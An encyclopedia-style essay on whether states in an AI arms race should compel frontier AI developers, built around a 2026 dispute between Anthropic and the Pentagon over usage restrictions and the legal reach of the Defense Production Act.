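# Government compulsion of frontier AI developers in military competition

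## Frontier AI developers, the military interest in them, and what compulsion means

A frontier AI developer is a company that can build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Only a handful exist, and armed forces have come to rely on their products, which has raised the question of whether a state in an arms race should force these companies to serve it. Compulsion here means using or threatening legal force to make a developer do something it would not agree to do. It ranges from an order to report test results to nationalization, the transfer of a company or its assets to state ownership. The fullest test of compulsion so far is the 2026 dispute between the developer Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

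In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). The Pentagon also puts Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in the top group. In a sworn statement supporting the Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, called Grok one of only four proprietary state-of-the-art models that can support national security work, and one of just three suited to Secret and Top Secret networks. Stanley was not a neutral judge, because the government wanted the court to dismiss a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power xAI's data centers, and its case was stronger if Grok looked hard to replace. The best Chinese models trail the American ones by some months. A frontier lead is the time by which one developer's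 best model is ahead of another's.

A frontier AI developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, the enormous set of numbers that computers adjust during training until the model gives useful answers. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who copies them and has enough hardware can run the model without its maker. A developer also has training data, the code for training and running models, and computing power, meaning data centers full of specialized chips, which it often rents from a cloud company. Much of what its staff know about making a large training run succeed is tacit knowledge, working skill that nobody has written down and that a state therefore cannot seize as a document. Capability transfer means moving the ability to run or build frontier models from a company to the state, or to another company the state chooses. The weights and hardware are enough to run an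 existing model, but building the next one requires the data, code, computing power and staff.

### What armed forces and intelligence agencies do with the models

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the Pentagon and other security agencies already used Claude for work including intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Two days later, on February 28, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, hours after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. US Central Command still used it during the strikes to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Olson (2026) in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

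Grok was also used in the same war. In the Department of Justice filing, Stanley swore that a government version of Grok had "enabled" US forces to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. It was used through the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software. Maven is now central to how the US military handles information. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. Asia Times pointed out that Stanley did not identify any of the 2,000 targets, so outsiders cannot tell which strikes depended on Grok or whether they hit the right targets.

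It is also unclear what the faster targeting achieved. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. By July the head of Central Command was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. On the first day a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not yet published its own findings. This matters for compulsion because the argument for forcing a developer depends on the models affecting the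 outcome of a conflict. There is good evidence from Iran that the models speed up targeting, but little evidence on whether they help to win.

The case from cyber operations is stronger. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed a report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic espionage, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to attack foreign networks, with about half a dozen of the company's engineers working inside the agency. Later that month, a US official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified American systems during a test the government had set up (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). The model could presumably find vulnerabilities in a rival's systems too.

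Most military use is more ordinary. The War Department said that over 1.3 million of its personnel had used its in-house AI platform, GenAI.mil, in the first five months, and that many tasks that once took months now took days.

### Why a commercial product became a military concern

These companies' models are general-purpose and were not intended as weapons. A model that drafts marketing emails can also sort intercepted messages, and one that finds software flaws for developers to fix can also find them for attackers. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June 2026 that frontier AI could soon accelerate both cyberattacks and cyber defense. Adversaries can also use commercially available products. Anthropic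 disclosed that an Iran-linked adversary had used Claude to try to target US naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

A second worry is that the military gets the best models late. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, Trump told security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". He also gave the agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so as to close the "capability gap" between the models available to the public and those available to the agencies. Small Wars Journal (2026) took that phrase as a tacit admission that classification rules and slow procurement had left soldiers with less capable AI than ordinary customers had.

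The military also depends on an AI developer after delivery, because a model is closer to a service than to a product like a shell, and its developer may be able to update it, restrict it or switch it off. TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* reported that when the order to drop Claude came, officials expected that finding and deploying a substitute could take three months or longer. Trump's memorandum addressed this dependence by requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of at most a year.

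Developers write their own concerns into usage restrictions, which are contract terms that forbid certain uses of a model. Anthropic had two, against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon instead wanted an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows. Both sides accept that the military makes military decisions, but they disagree about whether a supplier may decline in advance to take part in some of them.

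### The degrees of compulsion

Compulsion begins when the government uses, or threatens to use, powers that no ordinary customer has. Refusing to buy on a seller's terms is only hard bargaining, and Amodei conceded that choosing contractors is the Pentagon's prerogative. But by his account, the government also threatened to use two powers that ordinary customers lack. One was the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The other was a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, which bars its products from those systems.

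Seven degrees of compulsion can be set in order, according to how much of the developer's own decision-making passes to the state:

1. Required reporting: the state learns early what developers are training and what their models can do, and the developer loses some of its secrecy.
2. Priority access: the state gets served first when capacity is short, and the developer loses the freedom to decide which customers wait.
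3. Forced contract terms: the state may use an existing model for purposes the developer had excluded, and the developer loses its say over what the model is for.
4. Forced retraining: the state gets a model that performs tasks the old one refused, and the developer loses control over how its own product behaves.
5. Control over release: the state gains time to use a model, or to prepare defenses against it, before others have it, and the developer loses sales and command of its own calendar.
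6. Surrender of weights: the state gets a copy that it can run and the company cannot switch off, and the developer loses its main trade secret along with any means of enforcing limits.
7. State ownership: the state gains legal authority over the whole enterprise, including models not yet built, and the developer loses its independence.

Priority access has the longest legal history. Under the DPA, the government can place priority orders, which a company must fill before its other orders. It can also use the allocation power to decide how, and on what conditions, materials, services and facilities are distributed.

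Forcing a developer to accept new contract terms is different from forcing it to retrain its model, because a model's limits are set in two places. Some are in the contract, and lawyers can remove them quickly. Others are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, and a new contract doesn't remove those refusals. Removing them requires new work from the company's engineers, possibly against their will, which is a greater demand than requiring the company to sign new terms.

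The list is not ordered by cost. A company that must hold back its best model for months may lose more money than one that hands over a copy of the weights for use on a sealed military network.

Only the last degree changes who owns the company. Ownership is legal title, which covers the shares, the profits and the right to appoint managers. Control is the power to decide what the company builds, who may use it and when it is released. A government may own a few shares and have no control, or own none and still have a great deal because it can stop a release. The Cairo Review's June 2026 analysis, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, treats nationalization as the far end of a continuum and emphasizes custody, release authority, access and final decision rights.

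### Soft nationalization

In 2024, Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, built a forecast on this distinction. It expected the US government to gradually increase its control over American developers as security worries grew, leaving them in private hands rather than suddenly taking them over. The group called this process soft nationalization and listed thirteen sets of policy levers, among them government monitoring, security clearances for researchers, limits on customers, seats on company boards and, at the extreme, a full buyout. It doubted there would be an outright takeover because the industry had absorbed more than a trillion dollars of private money, the parent companies were among the largest in the world, American officials believed in competition, and the government could get most of what it wanted without buying anything. For the same reasons, the group thought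 a national project, a single state-led program that concentrates a country's frontier AI development, was unlikely.

Events have mostly followed the forecast. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the DPA to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. Trump then moved from oversight toward operational control, according to The Cairo Review. His executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, developers are to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them. The scheme is voluntary, but several AI executives reportedly believe that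 the government now expects early access whatever the order says. Later in June, the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Ownership has changed little, although Trump has shown interest in public stakes in the leading developers and the government already holds one in the chipmaker Intel.

Events fit Convergence Analysis's account less well in three respects. The group pictured a government that picks levers to suit its circumstances. In the Fable 5 affair, as The Cairo Review reconstructs it, officials, intelligence agencies and cloud companies improvised a decision with no settled rule about who had the authority to make it. Events also moved faster than the group's illustrations suggested, though it did not offer them as predictions. The mildest was set in 2027 and went little further than travel limits for key researchers and more government research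 money. Finally, the levers on the group's list drew developers closer to the state, whereas the Pentagon put a different kind of pressure on Anthropic by shutting it out of government work.

The term "soft nationalization" is arguably too broad. If it covers reporting rules and government contracts, then banks and drug companies went through it long ago. It is more useful for the higher degrees, where the state overrides a developer's decisions about its own models. The forecast also relies on legal and financial obstacles that might not stop a government that believed the next model would decide the balance of power.

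Anyone arguing for compulsion has to answer two objections. First, if several developers sell comparable models, a state refused by one can buy from another and does not need to force anyone. Second, coercion may damage the security it is meant to improve by driving away the researchers, investors and willing partners who produced the frontier lead.

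## The argument that an arms race justifies compulsion

People who want the state to force AI developers into its service usually start from a race with China. Their argument has five steps, although few of them set out all five:

1. Frontier AI will decide which state has the military advantage.
2. If our state does not get it, a rival will.
3. A private developer may refuse to supply it, delay it or let it leak.
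4. Buying from developers on terms they accept cannot remove that risk.
5. Therefore the state may compel them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the race argument to a wide audience. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at every mental task. He expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, to follow soon after. The argument reached an official document in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress created the Commission to study the security effects of trade with China. The report's first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. All twelve members of the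 Commission voted for the report.

### How well the premises hold up

The claim that frontier AI will decide military advantage is a forecast. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of months could decide a war, and that the entire US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. Pentagon officials have claimed less, with one telling Semafor that troops need models that give them "decision superiority". The war in Iran fits this smaller claim better, since the models sped up targeting but did not bring victory. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who wants developers to submit to the state, conceded in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that current models obviously do not rival the US military.

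The forecast may still prove right, because the models are improving fast. But a forecast about the 2030s is a better reason to prepare now than to seize anything. Aschenbrenner answers that if a government waits until the last moment, spies will already have taken the secrets.

The second premise, that a rival will get the technology if we do not, is weak because the rival may get it whatever we do. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) points out in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. AI also has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, so other states can match the frontier within months, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. If that is right, forcing American companies to serve the Pentagon would give the United States a lead of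 a few months at most. Aschenbrenner would reply that a few months could be enough once AI systems do most AI research themselves. Abiri's figures also measure general performance, which is only a rough guide to military value. The premise can still hold, but only if a short lead is worth a great deal, which nobody has shown yet.

The third premise combines three dangers, and the evidence for them differs. One of them, refusal, has happened, but it was narrow. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It refused only mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The limit on autonomous weapons could plausibly matter in a race with China, and Thompson expects America's adversaries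 to develop such weapons. It is much harder to see how mass surveillance of Americans would help the United States keep up with Chinese AI.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, also warned in a March 2026 memo that Anthropic might disable its model or change how it behaves in the middle of a military operation. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and cannot see what soldiers type into it. A reluctant developer therefore mainly threatens the supply of the next model. But a federal appeals court upheld a separate supply chain risk designation in September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026), so the courts have not settled how dangerous a reluctant supplier is.

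The government's own statements conflict on the fourth premise, that voluntary purchase cannot remove the risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives on February 24 that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University likewise said, in an Associated Press report carried by PBS, that Meta, Google and xAI had been willing to accept the Pentagon's policy on lawful uses. But a defense official told a reporter the same day that the problem with Anthropic's people was that "they are that good", according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). At the time, Claude was the only model in use for the military's most sensitive work. The premise therefore depends on how well one developer's model can replace another's.

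Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if three more conditions hold. Compulsion must get the government something it could not buy, it must do less damage than the danger it removes, and the official who orders it must have the legal authority to do so. Advocates of compulsion tend to pass over these conditions, perhaps because they look like delays in a race.

People who rely on the arms race argument are often worried about different things. Some fear that their country will move too slowly, some fear spies, and some fear that a company will overrule elected officials. These fears call for different measures, and a measure that helps with one can make another worse.

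### Speed

The Commission made the purest version of the speed argument, but its recommendation called for little compulsion and did not propose seizing a developer. It wanted Congress to fund leading AI, cloud and data center companies through multiyear contracts. It also wanted the defense secretary to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest rank in the system of priority orders. The compulsion would presumably fall on companies that make chips, servers and power equipment, and AI developers would mostly benefit.

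The need for speed can justify some compulsion. If a developer withholds a use that matters in battle and no other model will do, the state loses time that it would recover by forcing contract terms on the developer. The Pentagon holds a strong form of this view. According to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), the department believes it must have the most capable AI, without guardrails, to stay ahead of competitors.

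Speed is a poor argument for taking over a company. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that an industry discovers which ideas work through competition, and that public ownership would leave officials to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. Thierer opposes government control of technology in general, so his conclusion is unsurprising. Still, anyone who supports a takeover to make American developers move faster has to explain why officials would choose better than the companies that produced the lead. Forcing a company to retrain a model would probably also slow development by taking engineers away from the next one.

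Aschenbrenner only partly shares this view. He wants the United States to win, partly because a clear lead would let it slow down. If safety tests look ambiguous, a developer in a close commercial race cannot easily delay a training run for three months, but a government in charge of a combined effort could decide to "spend some of our lead" on safety. This requires much more control than the Commission wanted, because the state would have to be able to stop every leading developer at once.

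### Security against theft

Aschenbrenner puts more weight on theft, and says that security alone is almost enough to make a government project necessary. He argues that a lead is worthless if China can copy the model weights and the research methods behind them, and he doubts that any private company could withstand a full effort by Chinese intelligence. He thinks that withstanding one would require extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, work inside secure government-standard rooms, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical defense of data centers, and that only a government can provide some of these measures.

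*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports severe vulnerabilities in the security of frontier AI, based on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former cyber operatives, special forces operators and executives at leading AI companies. It also warns that a national project would itself be hard to set up and secure.

The theft argument supports mandatory reporting, legally binding security rules, and state control over where the weights are kept and who may handle them. It does not support an "any lawful use" clause, because a model that refuses to run an autonomous weapon is no easier to steal than one that agrees. Forcing developers to hand over weights could even increase the risk of theft, since every additional copy is another target and government networks are not obviously safer, given the flaws that Mythos found in classified systems.

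Preventing theft may also not need much compulsion. Developers lose their main asset when someone steals their weights, so they already have reason to accept help from intelligence agencies. Compulsion becomes relevant when their interests diverge from the state's, for example over barring valuable foreign researchers or accepting rules that slow the work down. In these cases, preventing theft conflicts with developing AI quickly. Aschenbrenner accepts "invasive restrictions" on the same researchers he needs to win the race.

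Even he does not demand state ownership. His project could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture of cloud companies, developers and the government. He expects the developers to merge "voluntarily", and his quotation marks suggest that he doubts the choice would be entirely free. He points out that private companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, and that his plan leaves an unusual amount in private hands by comparison. As of late 2026, the government is more involved than it was when he wrote, but the leading developers are still separate companies.

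### Democratic authority

In 2026, administration officials have mostly argued instead that an elected government, not a company, decides how the country fights. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, he accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon obey the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution. Hegseth said the company wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael called Anthropic's position "undemocratic" in remarks quoted by Lawfare, and said that no company would be allowed to add its own policies beyond what Congress had passed.

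The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, defended this view in court. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, its chief legal officer, Leigh Ann O'Neill (2026), argued that a company that sells into the defense market and presents itself as indispensable cannot then decide when the country may use its technology. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, argued in remarks quoted by Thompson that words such as "autonomous" and "defensive" have no settled meaning. If a contract allows autonomous systems for defense only, somebody has to decide whether protecting a ship during an offensive operation counts as defense, and Luckey thinks that person should answer to voters.

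If elected officials have the right to decide how their armed forces fight, they have it in peacetime too, even without a rival. An arms race makes a dispute with a supplier more damaging, but it does not strengthen the officials' claim to that right.

The usual reply is that declining a sale is not a veto, because a veto would stop the military from doing something by any means. Anthropic's refusal left the military free to use another company's model or build its own. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, accepts most of what officials say about control. Nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose its missions, he grants. But he argues that companies may choose their customers and that "neither side gets to conscript the other," so Anthropic can keep its limits and the Pentagon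 can find another vendor.

AFPI answers that the choice looks different once the military depends on a product. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems and then keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations, which he thinks creates a risk even if the company has no wish to sabotage anything. This is a fair point about dependence, since officials did expect to need months to replace Claude. But it mainly supports notice periods and a duty to help with the changeover, which Amodei repeatedly offered to do, according to the court record. AFPI was also defending the government's right to exclude Anthropic, so Thayer and Rozenshtein are closer than their tone suggests on whether the state may force an unwilling company to supply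 it.

Michael's stronger evidence was his sworn statement that, in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. That would give a supplier a say in the middle of an operation, which comes close to the veto Hegseth described. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage restrictions. It also found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those restrictions, so in practice the Pentagon would have interpreted Luckey's disputed words for itself.

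The argument also applies unevenly to Anthropic's two limits. Amodei's main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current models are not reliable enough, and a manufacturer may reasonably say so about its own product. His objection to mass domestic surveillance was a political one, that the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible. The complaint about unelected executives therefore has more force against the surveillance limit, but that limit matters less in a race with China.

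Democratic authority therefore supports the government's right to reject usage restrictions and buy elsewhere. If no substitute exists, it might support forcing a developer to accept the government's contract terms. It gives the government little reason to make engineers retrain a model and no reason to take their company.

### No state tolerates a private rival

Thompson agrees with Luckey but calls his own argument "much more basic and brutal". Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson takes the comparison literally. He argues that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every incentive to destroy it. If AI is becoming comparable to nuclear weapons, he says, either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position or the government will destroy the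 company or remove Amodei.

The economics writer Noah Smith reaches a similar conclusion in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argues that a state must hold a monopoly on the use of force, or it can no longer make laws or protect anyone. That is why Americans may own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs. Smith thinks no state, democratic or otherwise, will let private companies own something more powerful than its army. He repeats a warning from Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, that companies will bring nationalization on themselves if they take away white-collar jobs and also refuse to help the military.

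This is a plausible prediction but a weak justification, because the fact that states crush their rivals does not show that they should. Aschenbrenner likewise says that his main claim is descriptive. Three of the writers people cite most often for state control are therefore largely forecasting it, although each also prefers it to the alternative.

The argument from the monopoly on force also supports different measures from the ones the Pentagon threatened. A state that bans private tanks does not order carmakers to build tanks for it. And if the danger is a company that holds a superweapon, forcing it to give the Pentagon a copy would not reduce its power, because it would keep its own. Only control over release, custody of the weights or ownership would do that. Smith goes on to ask why governments do not regulate AI as they regulate weapons, and such rules would restrict developers without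 making them serve the military.

Dean Ball, who served in the Trump White House and led the drafting of its AI action plan, gave the opposing view in a post that Smith quotes. Ball agreed that the military should probably not accept policy limits from a vendor. But he noted that both the Biden and Trump administrations had accepted them, and said the sensible response was to cancel the contract and explain why. He argued that threatening the company's survival instead shows every investor that the government can take private property whenever it wants. That harm is serious even if Smith's premise is right, because the state currently has far more force than any AI company.

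### Legislatures as the source of the rules

Rozenshtein mainly objects that a cabinet secretary and a chief executive were bargaining over these rules at all. He wants Congress to decide which AI systems the military may buy, under what conditions, and what their makers must or must not build into them. He argues for this on democratic grounds and also on practical ones, because a company's refusal cannot restrain a government that can buy from someone else, and a statute, unlike a contract, survives a change of supplier or president.

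Several others have also argued that the executive branch should go through Congress. In a letter the day before Hegseth's deadline ran out, the Office of Rep. Whitesides (2026) told the Pentagon to bring any request for new powers to Congress instead of resorting to "brinkmanship with a single vendor". Cullen O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes requiring congressional approval before the executive branch deploys advanced AI in the functions it could most easily abuse. Michael's own appeal to what Congress has passed also supports this view, because Congress has passed very little on most of these questions. Rozenshtein notes that existing surveillance law was written long before AI could monitor millions of people at once, so "lawful" uses now include more than the law's drafters had in mind.

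The obvious objection is that Congress acts too slowly for an arms race. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reviews proposals on military AI that members of Congress introduced in 2026, but the Pentagon needed terms for its contracts that year. Congress could also side against developers and vote to make them supply the military. Such a law would have much more democratic legitimacy than a deadline set by one official, and people who object to compulsion only because the wrong branch of government ordered it would no longer have a reason to oppose it.

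### The race as a reason to avoid scrutiny

Abiri's article is about deregulation, but it bears on compulsion too. He calls the belief that a country must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He thinks the belief persists because it helps companies escape rules and gives politicians a simple story. OpenAI, for instance, told the government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Abiri presents this as part of a campaign against regulation.

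A year later the Pentagon used competition with other powers to argue for more control over developers. Companies and officials have drawn opposite conclusions from the same race, which suggests that the race alone does little to determine how much power the state should have over developers.

Abiri's point about motives does not refute anyone, since a convenient argument can still be true, but it is a good reason to insist on evidence. Officials have sometimes treated demands for evidence as an intrusion. When a judge temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic in March, Michael complained that the ruling came "during a time of conflict" and was an attempt to upend the president's role as commander in chief, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities*. The law behind the designation before that judge required officials to determine that no less intrusive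 measure was reasonably available. The district court found nothing in the records the government handed over about which other measures the Pentagon had considered.

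## Forcing a developer to supply its model: the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 so that the Truman administration could direct industry to support the Korean War. It originally had seven parts, called titles, and three remain in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Title I lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them first. Title III lets the president pay companies to expand production, through loans, grants and purchase commitments. Title VII contains definitions and several other powers, including the power to demand information from businesses. Of the three, only Title I could plausibly force a developer to supply a model.

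### How an order works

The president may use Title I whenever he "deems" it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Presidents have delegated this power. The Commerce Department runs the main system for industrial orders, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, and the Pentagon places its orders through it. The DPA defines national defense broadly enough to include energy production, homeland security and space, so an order for a model that analyzes intelligence would easily qualify.

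The president needs to find little else to issue an order to a single company. Title I requires more only when the government wants to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must then find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting that market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition on any use of Title I, but the statute requires them only for controls on civilian distribution. The difference matters for AI because, although the computing power needed to run a model is often scarce, the model itself would be hard to call scarce, since anyone who holds the file can copy it.

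An official then puts a priority rating on a contract or purchase order and specifies a delivery date. The company must normally accept the order and fill it before unrated work. It may not give the government higher prices or worse terms than comparable customers get, and it must pass the rating on to its own suppliers. If other customers have to wait, the DPA protects the company from their claims for damages.

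Section 700.13 of the Commerce Department's regulations sets out the grounds for refusing an order. A company that cannot deliver by the specified date must say so and offer the earliest date it can meet. A company may also reject an order if the buyer will not accept its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". Both of these grounds look useful to an AI developer, but Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that they apply only unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The administration that wants the model can therefore remove the regulatory defense, and the company would then have to rely on the statute and the Constitution.

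A company can ask the Commerce Department for an exception, but it must comply while it waits. Willfully disobeying an order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but its executives may well worry about prison. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, whose analysis Rozenshtein follows here, thinks a developer would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. A judge would probably be reluctant to second-guess the president on whether national defense requires the model, so the developer would do better to argue that the DPA does not cover what the order demands.

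### How governments have used Title I

Title I contains three powers, and governments have used some far more than others. The Pentagon routinely uses one of them, the priority order, for ordinary defense purchases, including software and IT services, and nobody seriously disputes its authority to do so.

The power to make a company accept a contract it does not want is less settled. Under the priority system, companies must normally accept rated orders for things they already sell, but governments have rarely tried to make them accept contracts for anything else. In March 2020 President Trump told his health secretary to use the DPA to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators, which the carmaker did not ordinarily produce. But General Motors was already working with a ventilator company, so no court had to decide whether it could have refused.

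The allocation power is the broadest of the three. It lets the president decide who gets materials, services and facilities, how much they get and on what conditions, as far as he thinks national defense requires. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, thinks the statute's wording is the kind that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". During the Korean War, the government used the power to ration aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian producers. Baker has documented that governments have barely used it since. Rozenshtein notes, however, that the first Trump administration and the Biden administration used the broader Title I powers to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic.

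Most of the DPA's recent prominence comes from spending rather than compulsion. In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million in Title III money for oil refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 included about $30.4 billion in DPA funding. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), Colin Grabow of the libertarian Cato Institute calls the law a general-purpose tool of economic intervention and complains that presidents of both parties now use it to subsidize favored industries.

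Two other episodes from 2026 involved less compulsion than they appear to. On June 11 Trump found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. That phrase comes from the DPA's provisions on voluntary agreements with industry. The *Defense Production Act* entry in the Congressional Record's 2026 index also lists an Energy Department order to restart oil production at the Sable Offshore pipeline in California. Sable had spent years trying to restart the pipeline despite opposition from state regulators, so the order is little evidence of how the DPA works against an unwilling company.

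### Existing products and new ones

Suppose a developer sells access to one frontier model, both on its own servers and on classified government networks. Its contracts forbid using the model for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it has trained the model to refuse some requests for either. The Pentagon first demands faster access to the model, then access without the contractual restrictions, then a version retrained to stop refusing those requests, and finally the model's weights.

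Rozenshtein argues that the legality of any such demand depends on whether the government can use the DPA to make a company provide something it does not currently make, and on whether the demand is for an existing product or a new one.

On the first question, agencies including the Department of Homeland Security have taken the broad view that a company must accept orders even for products it does not ordinarily make. The statute gives this view some support, because it lets the president require performance from any person he finds "capable" of it, which can include a company that does not already sell the product. Baker disagrees and thinks that if Congress had wanted to force companies into new lines of work, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The statute also grants the power to require acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which suggests that Congress meant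 this power to help the government get its orders filled first, not to stand on its own.

The major questions doctrine also favors Baker's reading. It requires clear words from Congress before the executive branch can claim vast economic or political power, and the Supreme Court recently relied on it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government would answer that Congress wrote the DPA to let presidents direct industry, so it is not an obscure clause that officials have stretched to cover the economy. That argument is good for priority orders but gets weaker as a demand moves further from what the company already sells.

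### Faster access to the existing model

The Pentagon would base its first demand on the clause that lets the president require defense contracts to "take priority over performance under any other contract or order". The developer would serve the Pentagon's requests before those of banks, software firms and all other customers.

The developer has almost no legal grounds to refuse the order, because it already sells the service and the Pentagon is willing to accept its standard terms. It could argue that it lacks the capacity to deliver by the date in the order, but that would only delay delivery. If the shortage is at the cloud company that rents it computing power, the developer would have to pass the order's priority rating on to that company.

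The practical weakness of a priority order is that the Pentagon would get the same model as other customers, with the same limits. The order would work well against a shortage of computing power, but it would not resolve a disagreement about what the model may do.

### The same model without usage restrictions

Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon was most likely making the second demand when it threatened Anthropic with the DPA in February 2026. The government would argue that the model's weights and capabilities stay the same and only the contract changes. It could present this demand as a priority order on new terms, but a regulation lets a company insist on its regularly established terms of sale unless the Commerce Department overrides that rule. The allocation power is the better route, because the president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, and an "any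 lawful use" clause is arguably such a condition.

The developer would reply that the restrictions are part of the service. It has never offered anyone the model without them, so the Pentagon is asking for a new product, which the DPA does not clearly let the Pentagon demand. The developer could add that Congress wrote the allocation power to share out scarce goods, whereas the Pentagon's complaint is not about scarcity.

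The record of the Anthropic dispute helps both sides. The Pentagon originally agreed to the company's restrictions, so they look like established terms. But Anthropic had already relaxed its ordinary rules for military customers, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations, which makes the restrictions look more like negotiable contract terms than a fixed part of the product.

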